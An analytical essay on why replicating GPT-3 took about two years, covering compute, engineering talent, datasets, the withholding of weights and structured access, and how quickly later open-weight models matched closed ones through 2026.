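Two free software packages handled much of the work of spreading a model over many GPUs. Nvidia released Megatron-LM in 2019 and Microsoft released DeepSpeed in February 2020, both before the GPT-3 paper. At first, Megatron-LM could only split individual layers. In April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues published their method and code for combining this with pipeline and data parallelism. Anyone who started earlier had to work out how to do so on their own.

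According to Cottier, the developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and BLOOM relied heavily on these tools, though Meta used its own version of ZeRO. Microsoft and Nvidia combined the two packages for Megatron-Turing NLG. DeepMind trained Gopher on Google's chips before Narayanan and colleagues had published, so the tools do not explain why Gopher took seven months.

Sid Black, who did the most work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and slow to extend, but that he was glad to have them and that Megatron-LM was "really fast". Cottier tried to put a time on what was missing and what was available:

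| Circumstance | Project | Estimated effect (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made open training code | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two months lost (one to six months) |
| No ready-made open training code | OPT-175B | Two weeks lost (one to six weeks) |
| No large open dataset or code to process one | GPT-NeoX-20B | Four weeks lost (one to ten weeks) |
| OpenAI's published training settings | GPT-NeoX-20B | One month saved (zero to three months) |

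He says these are guesses, but none of the central estimates is more than two months. He also thinks a developer who publishes every training setting saves an imitator about 8% of its compute costs.

Very few people did the engineering. Based on the contributions listed in the two papers, Cottier put the team sizes at 25 for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B. Two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. BigScience had hundreds of contributors, but Stas Bekman of Hugging Face told Cottier that its engineering group had "probably three". Cottier estimates that a team needed at least two years of combined experience working with models of a billion parameters or more, including debugging them.

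People could gain that experience only by training large models, which takes compute. EleutherAI's members learned on TPUs that Google had lent to Leahy, and BigScience's engineers learned from a failed 104-billion-parameter trial. The shortage of skill therefore came partly from an earlier shortage of chips. Cottier still gives skill a lot of weight. He reasoned that, after Chinchilla, about 100 more developers could afford a GPT-3-like model by August 2024, then cut his forecast to 20 because talent was scarce.

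### Why text was the smallest obstacle

Cottier estimates that GPT-3's raw dataset would cost $660,000 to produce (90% interval $270,000 to $1.3 million). He estimates that all the compute for an average project costs 31 times that amount and 16 times as much as labour.

Several groups avoided most of the expense of assembling training data because EleutherAI, a volunteer project, released its text dataset, the Pile, for free in January 2021. The start-up AI21 Labs used it for Jurassic-1, which Cottier thinks was ready by about June that year. EleutherAI began training GPT-NeoX-20B on it in November, around the time that Meta included eight of its parts in the training data for OPT-175B. In May 2022 a group at Tsinghua University began training GLM-130B, using the Pile as its English text.

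BigScience could not take this shortcut, because no comparable collection covered the 46 languages of its multilingual model. Assembling one took up part of its ten months of preparation.

Text was also easy to find because everyone trained on so little of it. More efficient training would have needed less compute but more text. A developer following the corrected Chinchilla formula would have needed 0.78 trillion tokens to match GPT-3, which is about two and a half passes through the Pile, or more than twice what BigScience had collected.

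Cottier's dollar figure also leaves out quality, which can matter as much as a large difference in compute. BigScience found this when its 13-billion-parameter trial model scored below the smaller Curie.

### Testing the ranking

The cost comparison supports compute as the main obstacle, but by a smaller margin than Cottier first estimated. His 2022 ratio of 16 to 1 between compute and labour counted only salaries as labour costs. In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues added benefits and equity, and valued the chips by their depreciation. Staff then made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, so compute cost about 1 to 2.5 times as much as staff.

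Prices are an imperfect guide to obstacles in any case. A salary does not show how few people could do the job, and a rental price is no help during a GPU shortage. The order in which each project obtained what it needed gives more direct evidence:

| Project | What it had early | What came last |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | The Pile in January 2021, training code by July | GPUs, in the second half of 2021 |
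| BigScience | A grant of computing time, probably in early 2021 | Text, a tested design and the final run's software, by March 2022 |
| Meta | Money and experienced staff | A team assigned to the job, in about September 2021 |
| Tsinghua | An experienced research group | A sponsor, on 26 April 2022, and a stable design at about the same time |

EleutherAI is the clearest case of a project that waited for chips. The Tsinghua group waited too, but its trials were still failing when it was offered access to them. BigScience's preparation took a long time more because of organisation, training data and engineering than because of chips, though the project may also have had to wait for the A100s it eventually used.

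A stronger objection to the ranking is that motive and sponsorship decided who tried at all. Cottier guesses that thousands of companies and most governments could have paid for the compute, yet he found only 13 GPT-3-like models. AI21 Labs built one with about $35 million in funding, while many richer companies did not try. If AI21's project cost $6 million, as Cottier estimates Meta's did, the company spent about a sixth of what it had raised. Cottier's list of what sped developers up also begins with publicity about GPT-3, followed by sponsored compute and then open-source tools.

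Sponsors mattered because even a short run requires a large cluster. The prices below follow the method of Cottier and colleagues, who add the cost of servers and networking to that of the chips. These prices are based on the 2018 price of a V100 and the 2020 price of a 40-gigabyte A100, so they are probably too low for Meta and BigScience, which had 80-gigabyte A100s.

| Model | GPUs | Approximate price of the cluster | Who provided it |
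|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10,000 V100s | $240 million | Microsoft |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96 A100s | $3 million | CoreWeave |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | $30 million | Meta |
| BLOOM | 384 A100s | $12 million | French state |
| GLM-130B | 768 A100s | $24 million | Zhipu.AI |

Of the four groups that offered outsiders their weights, only Meta used its own cluster. The other three wanted to build a large open model but couldn't until someone lent them the chips. An interested sponsor could remove that obstacle, as Zhipu.AI did within days. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, and Cottier explains their timing by how much attention they paid to scaling up.

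A late start seems to have delayed Meta more than a lack of chips did, because the company didn't form its team until most of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B had passed. If Meta had started much earlier, it would have had to work without the Pile or Narayanan and colleagues' code, but both had been public for at least four months when its engineers began.

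## How much delay withholding the weights bought

If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights with the paper in May 2020, outsiders would have had them that day, so withholding them delayed each group by at most the time it took that group to get a comparable or better model. That was 23 months for the researchers Meta approved to use OPT-175B, and 25 months for anyone who wanted to download a model freely, when BLOOM came out. It was only 7 months for DeepMind, which had by then trained a better model of its own.

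These maximums hold only if OpenAI would otherwise have published the weights at once, which is doubtful. It had released GPT-2, its previous model, in stages between February and November 2019. On the same schedule of about nine months, GPT-3's full weights would have come out in about February 2021, and withholding them would have added less delay.

| Who lacked the weights | What ended the wait | Most delay compared with publishing at once | Most delay compared with a nine-month staged release |
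|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Its own model, Gopher | 7 months | None |
| AI21 Labs | Its own model, Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 14 months | 5 months |
| Approved researchers | OPT-175B | 23 months | 14 months |
| Anyone | BLOOM | 25 months | 16 months |

Even 7 months is probably too high an estimate of how long withholding the weights delayed DeepMind. DeepMind had the chips and the engineers, had begun to scale up language models before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and wanted to train its own. Having GPT-3's weights might not have helped it finish Gopher any sooner. AI21, by contrast, wanted to sell access to a language model. With the weights and a licence that allowed commercial use, it could have opened its service without paying for a training run. Withholding the weights protected OpenAI's new business from companies like AI21 more than it protected a technical lead over DeepMind.

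Individuals would have gained less from the weights than the 25-month gap suggests, because few could have run the model. Holding its 350 gigabytes of weights takes eleven GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in 2020. In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that by late 2022 hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run such a model themselves. That is still far more than the number of organisations that had trained one.

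### What people could do without the weights

OpenAI's customers could use GPT-3 from June 2020, subject to a waiting list. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) announced that OpenAI had recently ended the list, so anyone in a supported country could sign up at least two months before Meta released OPT-175B. For people who only wanted GPT-3 to write or summarise text, withholding the weights caused little delay once they had an account.

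Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, calls this arrangement structured access. In *Structured access* (2022), he describes it as controlled, "arm's length" interaction with an AI system that the developer keeps in its possession. The developer must limit how people use the system and stop them from modifying it to get around those limits. His *Sharing Powerful AI Models* uses GPT-3 as its main example. OpenAI banned some uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could watch for violations and cut off offenders. Over time it also let customers fine-tune the model on their own data and get its embeddings of text.

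API access cost more than running a model independently, at least for heavy users. Cottier estimates that a day of running BLOOM on rented chips would cost $240 and produce 150 million English words. The same amount of text from OpenAI's API would have cost about $4,000. Someone with the weights could also ignore OpenAI's rules and limits on output, and examine the numbers inside the network.

Shevlane argues in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his Oxford doctoral thesis, that structured access still works after rival models appear if every company with a similar model also guards against misuse. A freely available copy, or another company's unmonitored API, would undermine it. Gopher did not affect OpenAI's ability to control misuse because DeepMind let nobody outside the company use it. OPT-175B and BLOOM weakened that control, and BLOOM had the larger effect because BigScience did not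 vet the people who downloaded it.

### Withholding weights and withholding knowledge

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published its design, most of its training settings and its test results. The results mattered most to Google and DeepMind, which, according to Cottier, mainly lacked an appreciation of how useful such a model would be. He thinks developers should be most careful about publishing insights about algorithms, followed by training data. He ranks trained models third, ahead of software tools and training code.

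He also estimated that if neither the GPT-3 paper nor Kaplan and colleagues' scaling-laws paper had appeared, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. His 90% interval runs from 1 to 18 months. DeepMind's early start on large language models fits the shorter end of that range, though it might have moved more slowly without the push from GPT-3.

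A second group would have taken an estimated six months to make the same discovery, and outsiders might have waited much longer to hear of it. If DeepMind had made the discovery after six months and then held back its paper for nine, as Cottier thinks it did with Gopher, outsiders would have learned of such models in August 2021, 15 months later than they did. Open groups would still have had to find chips and train a model, although cheaper computing would have made that easier than in 2020. On these assumptions, keeping the discovery secret could have added a good part of a year or more to the lag, on top of any delay from withholding the weights.

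Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper by nine, counting from when each could have been ready if the company had worked on publication as fast as possible. Both companies seem to have done this partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but he did not estimate by how much.

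The delay in announcing GPT-3 probably set EleutherAI back by almost as long, since its founders started within weeks of reading about the model. It may have made less difference to Meta, which took more than 15 months to form a team anyway. DeepMind's longer delay withheld less new information, because GPT-3 had already shown what a very large model could do, but it did conceal for a year that a second laboratory had trained a better one.

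Cottier thinks OpenAI could plausibly have waited longer to publish without losing credit for being first, but says he lacks the evidence to be confident. Waiting would have been commercially awkward, because OpenAI opened its API two weeks after the paper appeared and could hardly have sold access to GPT-3 without telling customers what the model could do.

### Why GPT-2 was easier to copy

OpenAI had tried to control the spread of a language model once before. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2 and published the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, along with some of the code. It held back three larger versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use them to generate misleading text. Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, traced what other researchers did next:

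| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announce Grover, a similar model built to write fake news, and send the largest version to researchers who email them |
| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announces his own version of the largest GPT-2 and plans to publish it |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, publish a replica with 1.5 billion parameters |
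| September | Salesforce publishes a model with 1.6 billion parameters |
| November | OpenAI publishes the largest GPT-2 |

Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI, changed his mind and kept his model private. OpenAI's policy staff explained their worries about disinformation to him but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that laboratories should feel free to be cautious with more dangerous models later. Leahy did not want to become known for breaking that norm of caution. His model also turned out to be much worse than the original, so publishing it would have mattered less than he had supposed.

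Gokaslan and Cohen published their replica six months after OpenAI's announcement. It was the first that anyone could download, and it came close to the original on tests of text prediction. Shevlane estimates that a malicious user would have had to wait four to seven months to download something similar to the full GPT-2, and he calls the staged release a partial success. An OpenAI employee admitted to him that the existence of similar models had contributed to the company's decision to publish the largest version.

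The main difference between replicating GPT-2 and replicating GPT-3 was cost. Shevlane puts the cloud computing for the largest GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000. Cottier's central estimates put GPT-3's final training run at 240 to 480 times that cost, and Meta's later copy at 34 to 68 times. GPT-2 would also generally fit on a single GPU. Leahy told Shevlane that he mostly just had to plug the parts together for GPT-2, but that he could not possibly have built GPT-3 alone.

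Very few groups could have copied GPT-3, so OpenAI did not have to persuade many people to hold back. With GPT-2, it would have needed the cooperation of a whole research field. Shevlane points out that nearly 500 organisations contributed papers to one large machine-learning conference in 2020. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing, and a student with some free computing time could have released a copy.

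Google provided that free computing time. Leahy used about $43,000 worth, and Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth, much of it on trial models that turned out worse than their first. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its TPUs, which competed with Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia had a similar reason to publish its Megatron code. Chip companies could profit when others copied a model that its developer had withheld.

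Google could not lend EleutherAI enough TPUs to repeat this with GPT-3. By December 2020, the group was ready to give up on a model of that size, but then CoreWeave offered to buy GPUs. CoreWeave had begun as a Bitcoin-mining company and was moving into cloud computing. It had no machine-learning engineers, so EleutherAI could help it find out what hardware such models needed. In March 2021 Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, criticised Google for helping to create GPT-3 replicas while promoting its own principles of responsible AI.

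GPT-3's size seems to account for most of the two-year delay in replicating it. OpenAI withheld the weights of both GPT-2 and GPT-3, but outsiders replicated GPT-2, the smaller model, in 6 months, while GPT-3 took 25. The wait grew only about fourfold, even though the cost was a hundred times higher. During those 25 months, the cost of copying GPT-3 fell sharply and motivated groups found sponsors. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had published GPT-2's code but not GPT-3's.

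### Whether closure provoked the open projects

Some people, including EleutherAI's founders, built open models because OpenAI had not released its own. Meta's engineers complained in their OPT paper that restricted access had made it harder for researchers to understand large models, and BigScience said it wanted more than a few companies to have full access. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had created a "mystique" around GPT-2, and that putting something off limits makes it more enticing to people like him.

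The reaction to OpenAI withholding GPT-3's weights cannot have given outsiders a model of GPT-3's class sooner than publication would have. BLOOM came out 25 months after OpenAI could have published GPT-3. But the wait would have been longer if nobody had minded the restriction. BigScience might have built a model anyway, because GPT-3 was poor in most of the languages BigScience cared about, but EleutherAI would have had much less reason to exist.

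Withholding the weights may have hurt OpenAI more in the longer run. Outsiders building their own models had to assemble datasets such as the Pile, write software and learn skills, all of which they could reuse. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which one group publishes a dataset, a tool or a small model and others use it to build a larger model. Outsiders who already had GPT-3's weights might have put less effort into learning to train such models. But they could also have used the weights to improve their own models, and might have caught up faster that way.

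A related objection is that OpenAI drew attention to the model it was withholding. Publicity about GPT-3 comes first on Cottier's list of what sped up similar models. But most of it came from the paper and from what people did with the API, and publishing the weights would probably have attracted just as much attention. The objection therefore applies more to announcing GPT-3 than to withholding its weights, although Leahy's experience with GPT-2 shows that secrecy itself can attract some imitators.

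### EleutherAI's case for publishing

When Black and colleagues released GPT-NeoX-20B, they argued against withholding models for safety reasons. They thought that keeping weights private was "insufficient to prevent misuse" and mainly prevented people outside a few organisations from studying the models. They believed that companies and governments that could afford to train a large model were far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual. They also objected that people who opposed releasing language models did not propose to stop using the models themselves.

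The argument about misuse is weaker for the period when only the developers had the weights, because training a model costs much more than running one. Cottier considered a campaign that produced text equal to 1% of all Twitter posts for a year. Running BLOOM for this would cost about $410,000, including $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for labour. Meta's computing for OPT-175B cost about $6 million, and building the model required rare engineering skills. A government or company could therefore easily afford such a campaign but be unable to build the model for it. Withholding the weights hindered such a group, unless it could use a developer's API without getting caught.

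Governments and companies may pose the greater danger while individuals still add to it. Black and colleagues compared the two groups, but the effect of a release depends on how much extra harm the people who gain access do, which the comparison does not settle.

EleutherAI's case for releasing weights was stronger when it came to research. It cited seven earlier works on the limits and ethics of language models that had depended on published models. Researchers need the weights to study some questions, such as how a network stores facts or how its abilities develop during training. EleutherAI published a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps of its run, so researchers could follow the model through 150 stages of training, which OpenAI's API did not allow.

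Shevlane replies that researchers learned a great deal about GPT-3 through the API, including how often it repeated falsehoods and what biases it had, but he agrees that they needed more access. He proposes that companies give approved researchers special accounts, offer checkpoints from earlier in training, and run researchers' analysis code on the model without handing over the weights. In early 2022 these were mostly suggestions. Price was also a barrier, and EleutherAI could not afford to run few-shot tests of GPT-3. OpenAI offered subsidised credits to researchers who studied topics such as bias and misuse, but it decided who got them.

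The API was therefore a partial substitute for the weights in research on a model's behaviour, but outsiders studying a model's internal workings had to use smaller models until 2022. Publishing the weights would not by itself have given every researcher access. Black and colleagues acknowledged that people would also need computing power, and hoped to help researchers get it. Even their 20-billion-parameter model ran most economically on two high-end gaming GPUs or one workstation GPU.

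### What OpenAI did with the time

Defenders of withholding argue that delay gives a developer time to learn about a model's risks while it can still act on them. Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time people understand a technology's effects, they can no longer reverse them. OpenAI could change its rules or withdraw access to GPT-3 when it discovered a problem. But Rowan Zellers, the lead author of the Grover paper, thought the greatest danger lay in not releasing models like GPT-2, because researchers would then have no defence ready when an adversary built one. His team had published programs that detected Grover's fake articles.

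By March 2022, OpenAI had found that it had misjudged how people would misuse GPT-3. It had expected mainly political disinformation and had limited the length of the model's output because earlier propaganda campaigns had used long articles. A trial with longer outputs showed that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts spreading or promoting misleading content might be the bigger danger. It also found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies, which it had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common.

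OpenAI used the time to build software that recognised hate speech, harassment and other banned content. It filtered training data for later models with this software, and also developed InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The company admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It had also filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it could have, because it saw the model as a research project and had not planned to sell it.

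Much of this work protected only OpenAI's service, since a filter on the API doesn't affect someone who runs BLOOM on rented chips. OpenAI's lessons about the kinds of misuse to expect could help other developers, and it discussed them with companies that offered language models. It also co-organised a workshop on the use of language models in propaganda. But OpenAI published its account only two months before OPT-175B came out, which left the public and other developers little time to use it to prepare for open weights.

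The groups that released open models also took some precautions, such as Meta's vetting and BigScience's licence, but licence terms are difficult to enforce. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had considered using licences to prevent misuse of its models but saw that they would not stop, for example, authoritarian governments.

### What misuse between 2020 and 2022 can show

OpenAI reported that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3. This is the best evidence that controlling the model had some value, because OpenAI could not have cut those people off if they had been running their own copies. If OpenAI had published the weights, few of them would have needed a cluster to get around its rules, because another company could have hosted the model without restricting how customers used it.

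The number is weak evidence of how much harm OpenAI prevented. OpenAI did not report how serious the cases were, how many people it failed to catch, or how many of those it stopped switched to other tools. From June 2021, a spammer could download GPT-J-6B, which was much weaker than GPT-3 but might have been good enough for advertisements. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its way of offering the model worked. It wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

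The kinds of misuse OpenAI described also give only modest support to the case for delay. Spam and offensive role-play are harmful, but society did not obviously need two years to prepare for them. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 for fear of large-scale machine-written disinformation. That fear had not come true when the company reviewed the release in November 2019, and disinformation was not the main problem it described with GPT-3. OpenAI's controls may have discouraged propagandists from trying, or propagandists may have had little use for the model, in which case they would not have done much with the weights either.

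## Whether later open models took as long

Open developers matched later closed models much sooner than they had matched GPT-3. A freely downloadable model equalled GPT-4 after about 14 months, compared with 25 months for GPT-3. By 2026, the best open models were three to ten months behind closed ones by most measurements. These lags are based on test scores, so an open model could catch up even if its design was unlike the closed model's, whereas Meta had set out to copy GPT-3.

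### GPT-4 and o1

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which allows comparisons between models released years apart. The scores below come from the October 2025 edition.

| Closed model | ECI | Open model | ECI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 125 | 14 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 128 | 16 months |
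| o1, December 2024 | 141 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version, May 2025 | 140 | 6 months |

Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as level with GPT-4 because the one-point difference between them is well within the error of its index. The May 2026 edition gives GPT-4 a confidence interval of 121.5 to 134. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scores higher than GPT-4, but the interval is too wide to show that it was better. The lag is similar on WeirdML, a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's model took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level there.

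Matching GPT-4's training compute was far more expensive than matching GPT-3's. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 67 times as much as GPT-3, and Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1-405B. But developers no longer needed that much compute to match GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, an open model from June 2024, scored 125.5 with a seventh of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full release. An Epoch AI newsletter from that month, listed in the institute's *Open-weight models*, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

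The lag in the table is six months because it runs to DeepSeek's 28 May 2025 update of R1, which scored within a point of o1. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 144. The first version of R1 may have been close enough to o1 to count as a tie, which would make the lag under two months.

R1's good benchmark scores did not necessarily make it useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open models from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks behind the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, but if the standard is paid work, open models took longer to match o1 than the release dates suggest.

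### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI's first study of the subject, in 2024, estimated the lag at about a year. It came out before R1, when the main recent example was the long wait for an open model as good as GPT-4. The estimate depended on which benchmarks the researchers chose, because Epoch AI's published data for such comparisons list scores on individual benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

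In October 2025, Epoch used its index to calculate that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score that both kinds of model had reached, Epoch measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach it, counting a statistical tie as catching up. It then averaged these times.

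This explains why the average is so much shorter than the 14 months open developers took to match GPT-4. That wait affects only the scores near GPT-4's, and open developers reached many other scores faster. When Llama 3.1-405B came out in July 2024, Epoch rated it level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out a month earlier.

For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found an average lag of four months. They used a different method:

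1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open model with the highest score so far.
2. They looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it.
3. They counted the days since that date, then averaged the counts.

To decide whether a difference was significant, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as tied with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

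Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The more lenient rule gives a shorter lag because it also counts Kimi K2.6 as tied with somewhat stronger and more recent closed models.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew. Four months is inside the confidence interval of the earlier estimate, and the two estimates used different methods. The earlier method left out scores that no open model had yet reached, while the newer one adds a day to the lag for every day that passes without a better open model.

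Edwards and Emberson think their figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Developers of closed models also do not release some of their best models, and Epoch cannot score a model without enough public results.

### Other measurements since 2025

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag of open models at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Part of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open Chinese models through other companies' servers, and faults in those services can lower the scores.

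Another explanation is that open developers pay more attention to the public tests. Interconnects, a newsletter that favours open models, suggests that Chinese laboratories do so slightly more than American ones because they want to seem close behind. This is a guess about motives, and the newsletter also calls the models genuinely strong. In early 2026, it estimated that the gap was steady at about six months.

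The lag also varies with the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, on computer hacking. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI therefore estimated that it was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. These estimates may not hold for skills other than hacking.

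Even a short lag can leave a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, two new closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

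*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range. GLM-5.3 could still do real damage. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Epoch also found open models about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

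Some of the shortest estimates measure the lag only on the day an open model appears, when it is at its lowest, since it then grows until the next open release. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured it this way using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

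The most recent measurement, published on 3 December 2026 in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The gap in scores was still large. A few weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* had listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading closed model at 65.

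### What changed after 2022

The clearest change is that companies with large clusters began to release their model weights. EleutherAI, BigScience and the Tsinghua group had all depended on someone else's chips, whereas Meta, Alibaba and later OpenAI trained open models on their own budgets. Meta used about 120 times as much compute for Llama 3.1-405B as OpenAI had for GPT-3, according to Epoch's estimates.

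These companies expected to benefit from releasing open models. The Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises several business reasons listed by the research firm RedMonk. Nvidia's open models help it sell chips, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract cloud customers. China's government also supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. Z.ai supplied the GPUs for GLM-130B when it was called Zhipu.AI.

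Developers also learned to get more from each operation. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, scored 132 with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Part of the improvement came from training on more text. Epoch AI found that training text per active parameter in open models had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Recent models used 20 times more than DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended. Methods may plausibly have spread faster than before, but these figures don't measure how much open developers learned from published papers, from hiring experienced people or from their own experiments.

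A third possible cause is distillation, which here means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer can collect these outputs by sending a closed model many questions through its API, without seeing the weights. Withholding the weights gives less protection if competitors can learn from the outputs.

How much distillation shortened the lag is conjecture. An estimate would require comparing otherwise similar models trained with and without distilled data, and nobody has published such a comparison at this scale. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to have made much of their progress through distillation, and that several of the leading ones deny it. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies, according to @IT.

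Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as closed developers make distillation harder. A wider gap would not show how important distillation had been, because restrictions on chips could also be responsible. The US government was tightening its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at the same time, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it had fewer chips.

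### How Cottier's forecasts turned out

In late 2022, Cottier predicted that about 20 more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. According to Epoch's tables, at least five did so with dense models: Alibaba, 01.AI, MosaicML, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Inflection AI and xAI also passed 10²³ FLOP, but the tables do not show whether their models were dense. The tables cover only models with benchmark results and often give no compute figure, so the true number is higher, but we can't tell from them whether 20 was about right.

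Cottier also expected future leading models to be at least as difficult to replicate as GPT-3, mainly because of the compute they would need. As he predicted, matching GPT-4 by training on a similar scale was expensive. But outsiders waited less time for open models that matched GPT-4 and o1 than they had for GPT-3, because companies that already had the compute chose to release their models.

His forecast that the leading laboratories would become more secretive has held up well. He was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less on average than in 2022. Anyone could calculate GPT-3's training compute from OpenAI's paper, but Epoch AI has no compute estimate for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro and calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. OpenAI did release an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. It scored 141, while GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two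 days later, scored 150. Google also published the weights of its Gemma models but not those of its stronger Gemini models.

Cottier expected this secrecy to keep prompting open releases for at least five years, until late 2027. He was 70% confident that at least one developer able to match the best models within a year would keep sharing such models on purpose. So far that has happened, though commercial and national interests seem to explain more of it than frustration with closed laboratories. He had named Meta as a likely developer to do this, but in 2026 Meta kept the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, private. By then, most of the strongest open models came from China.
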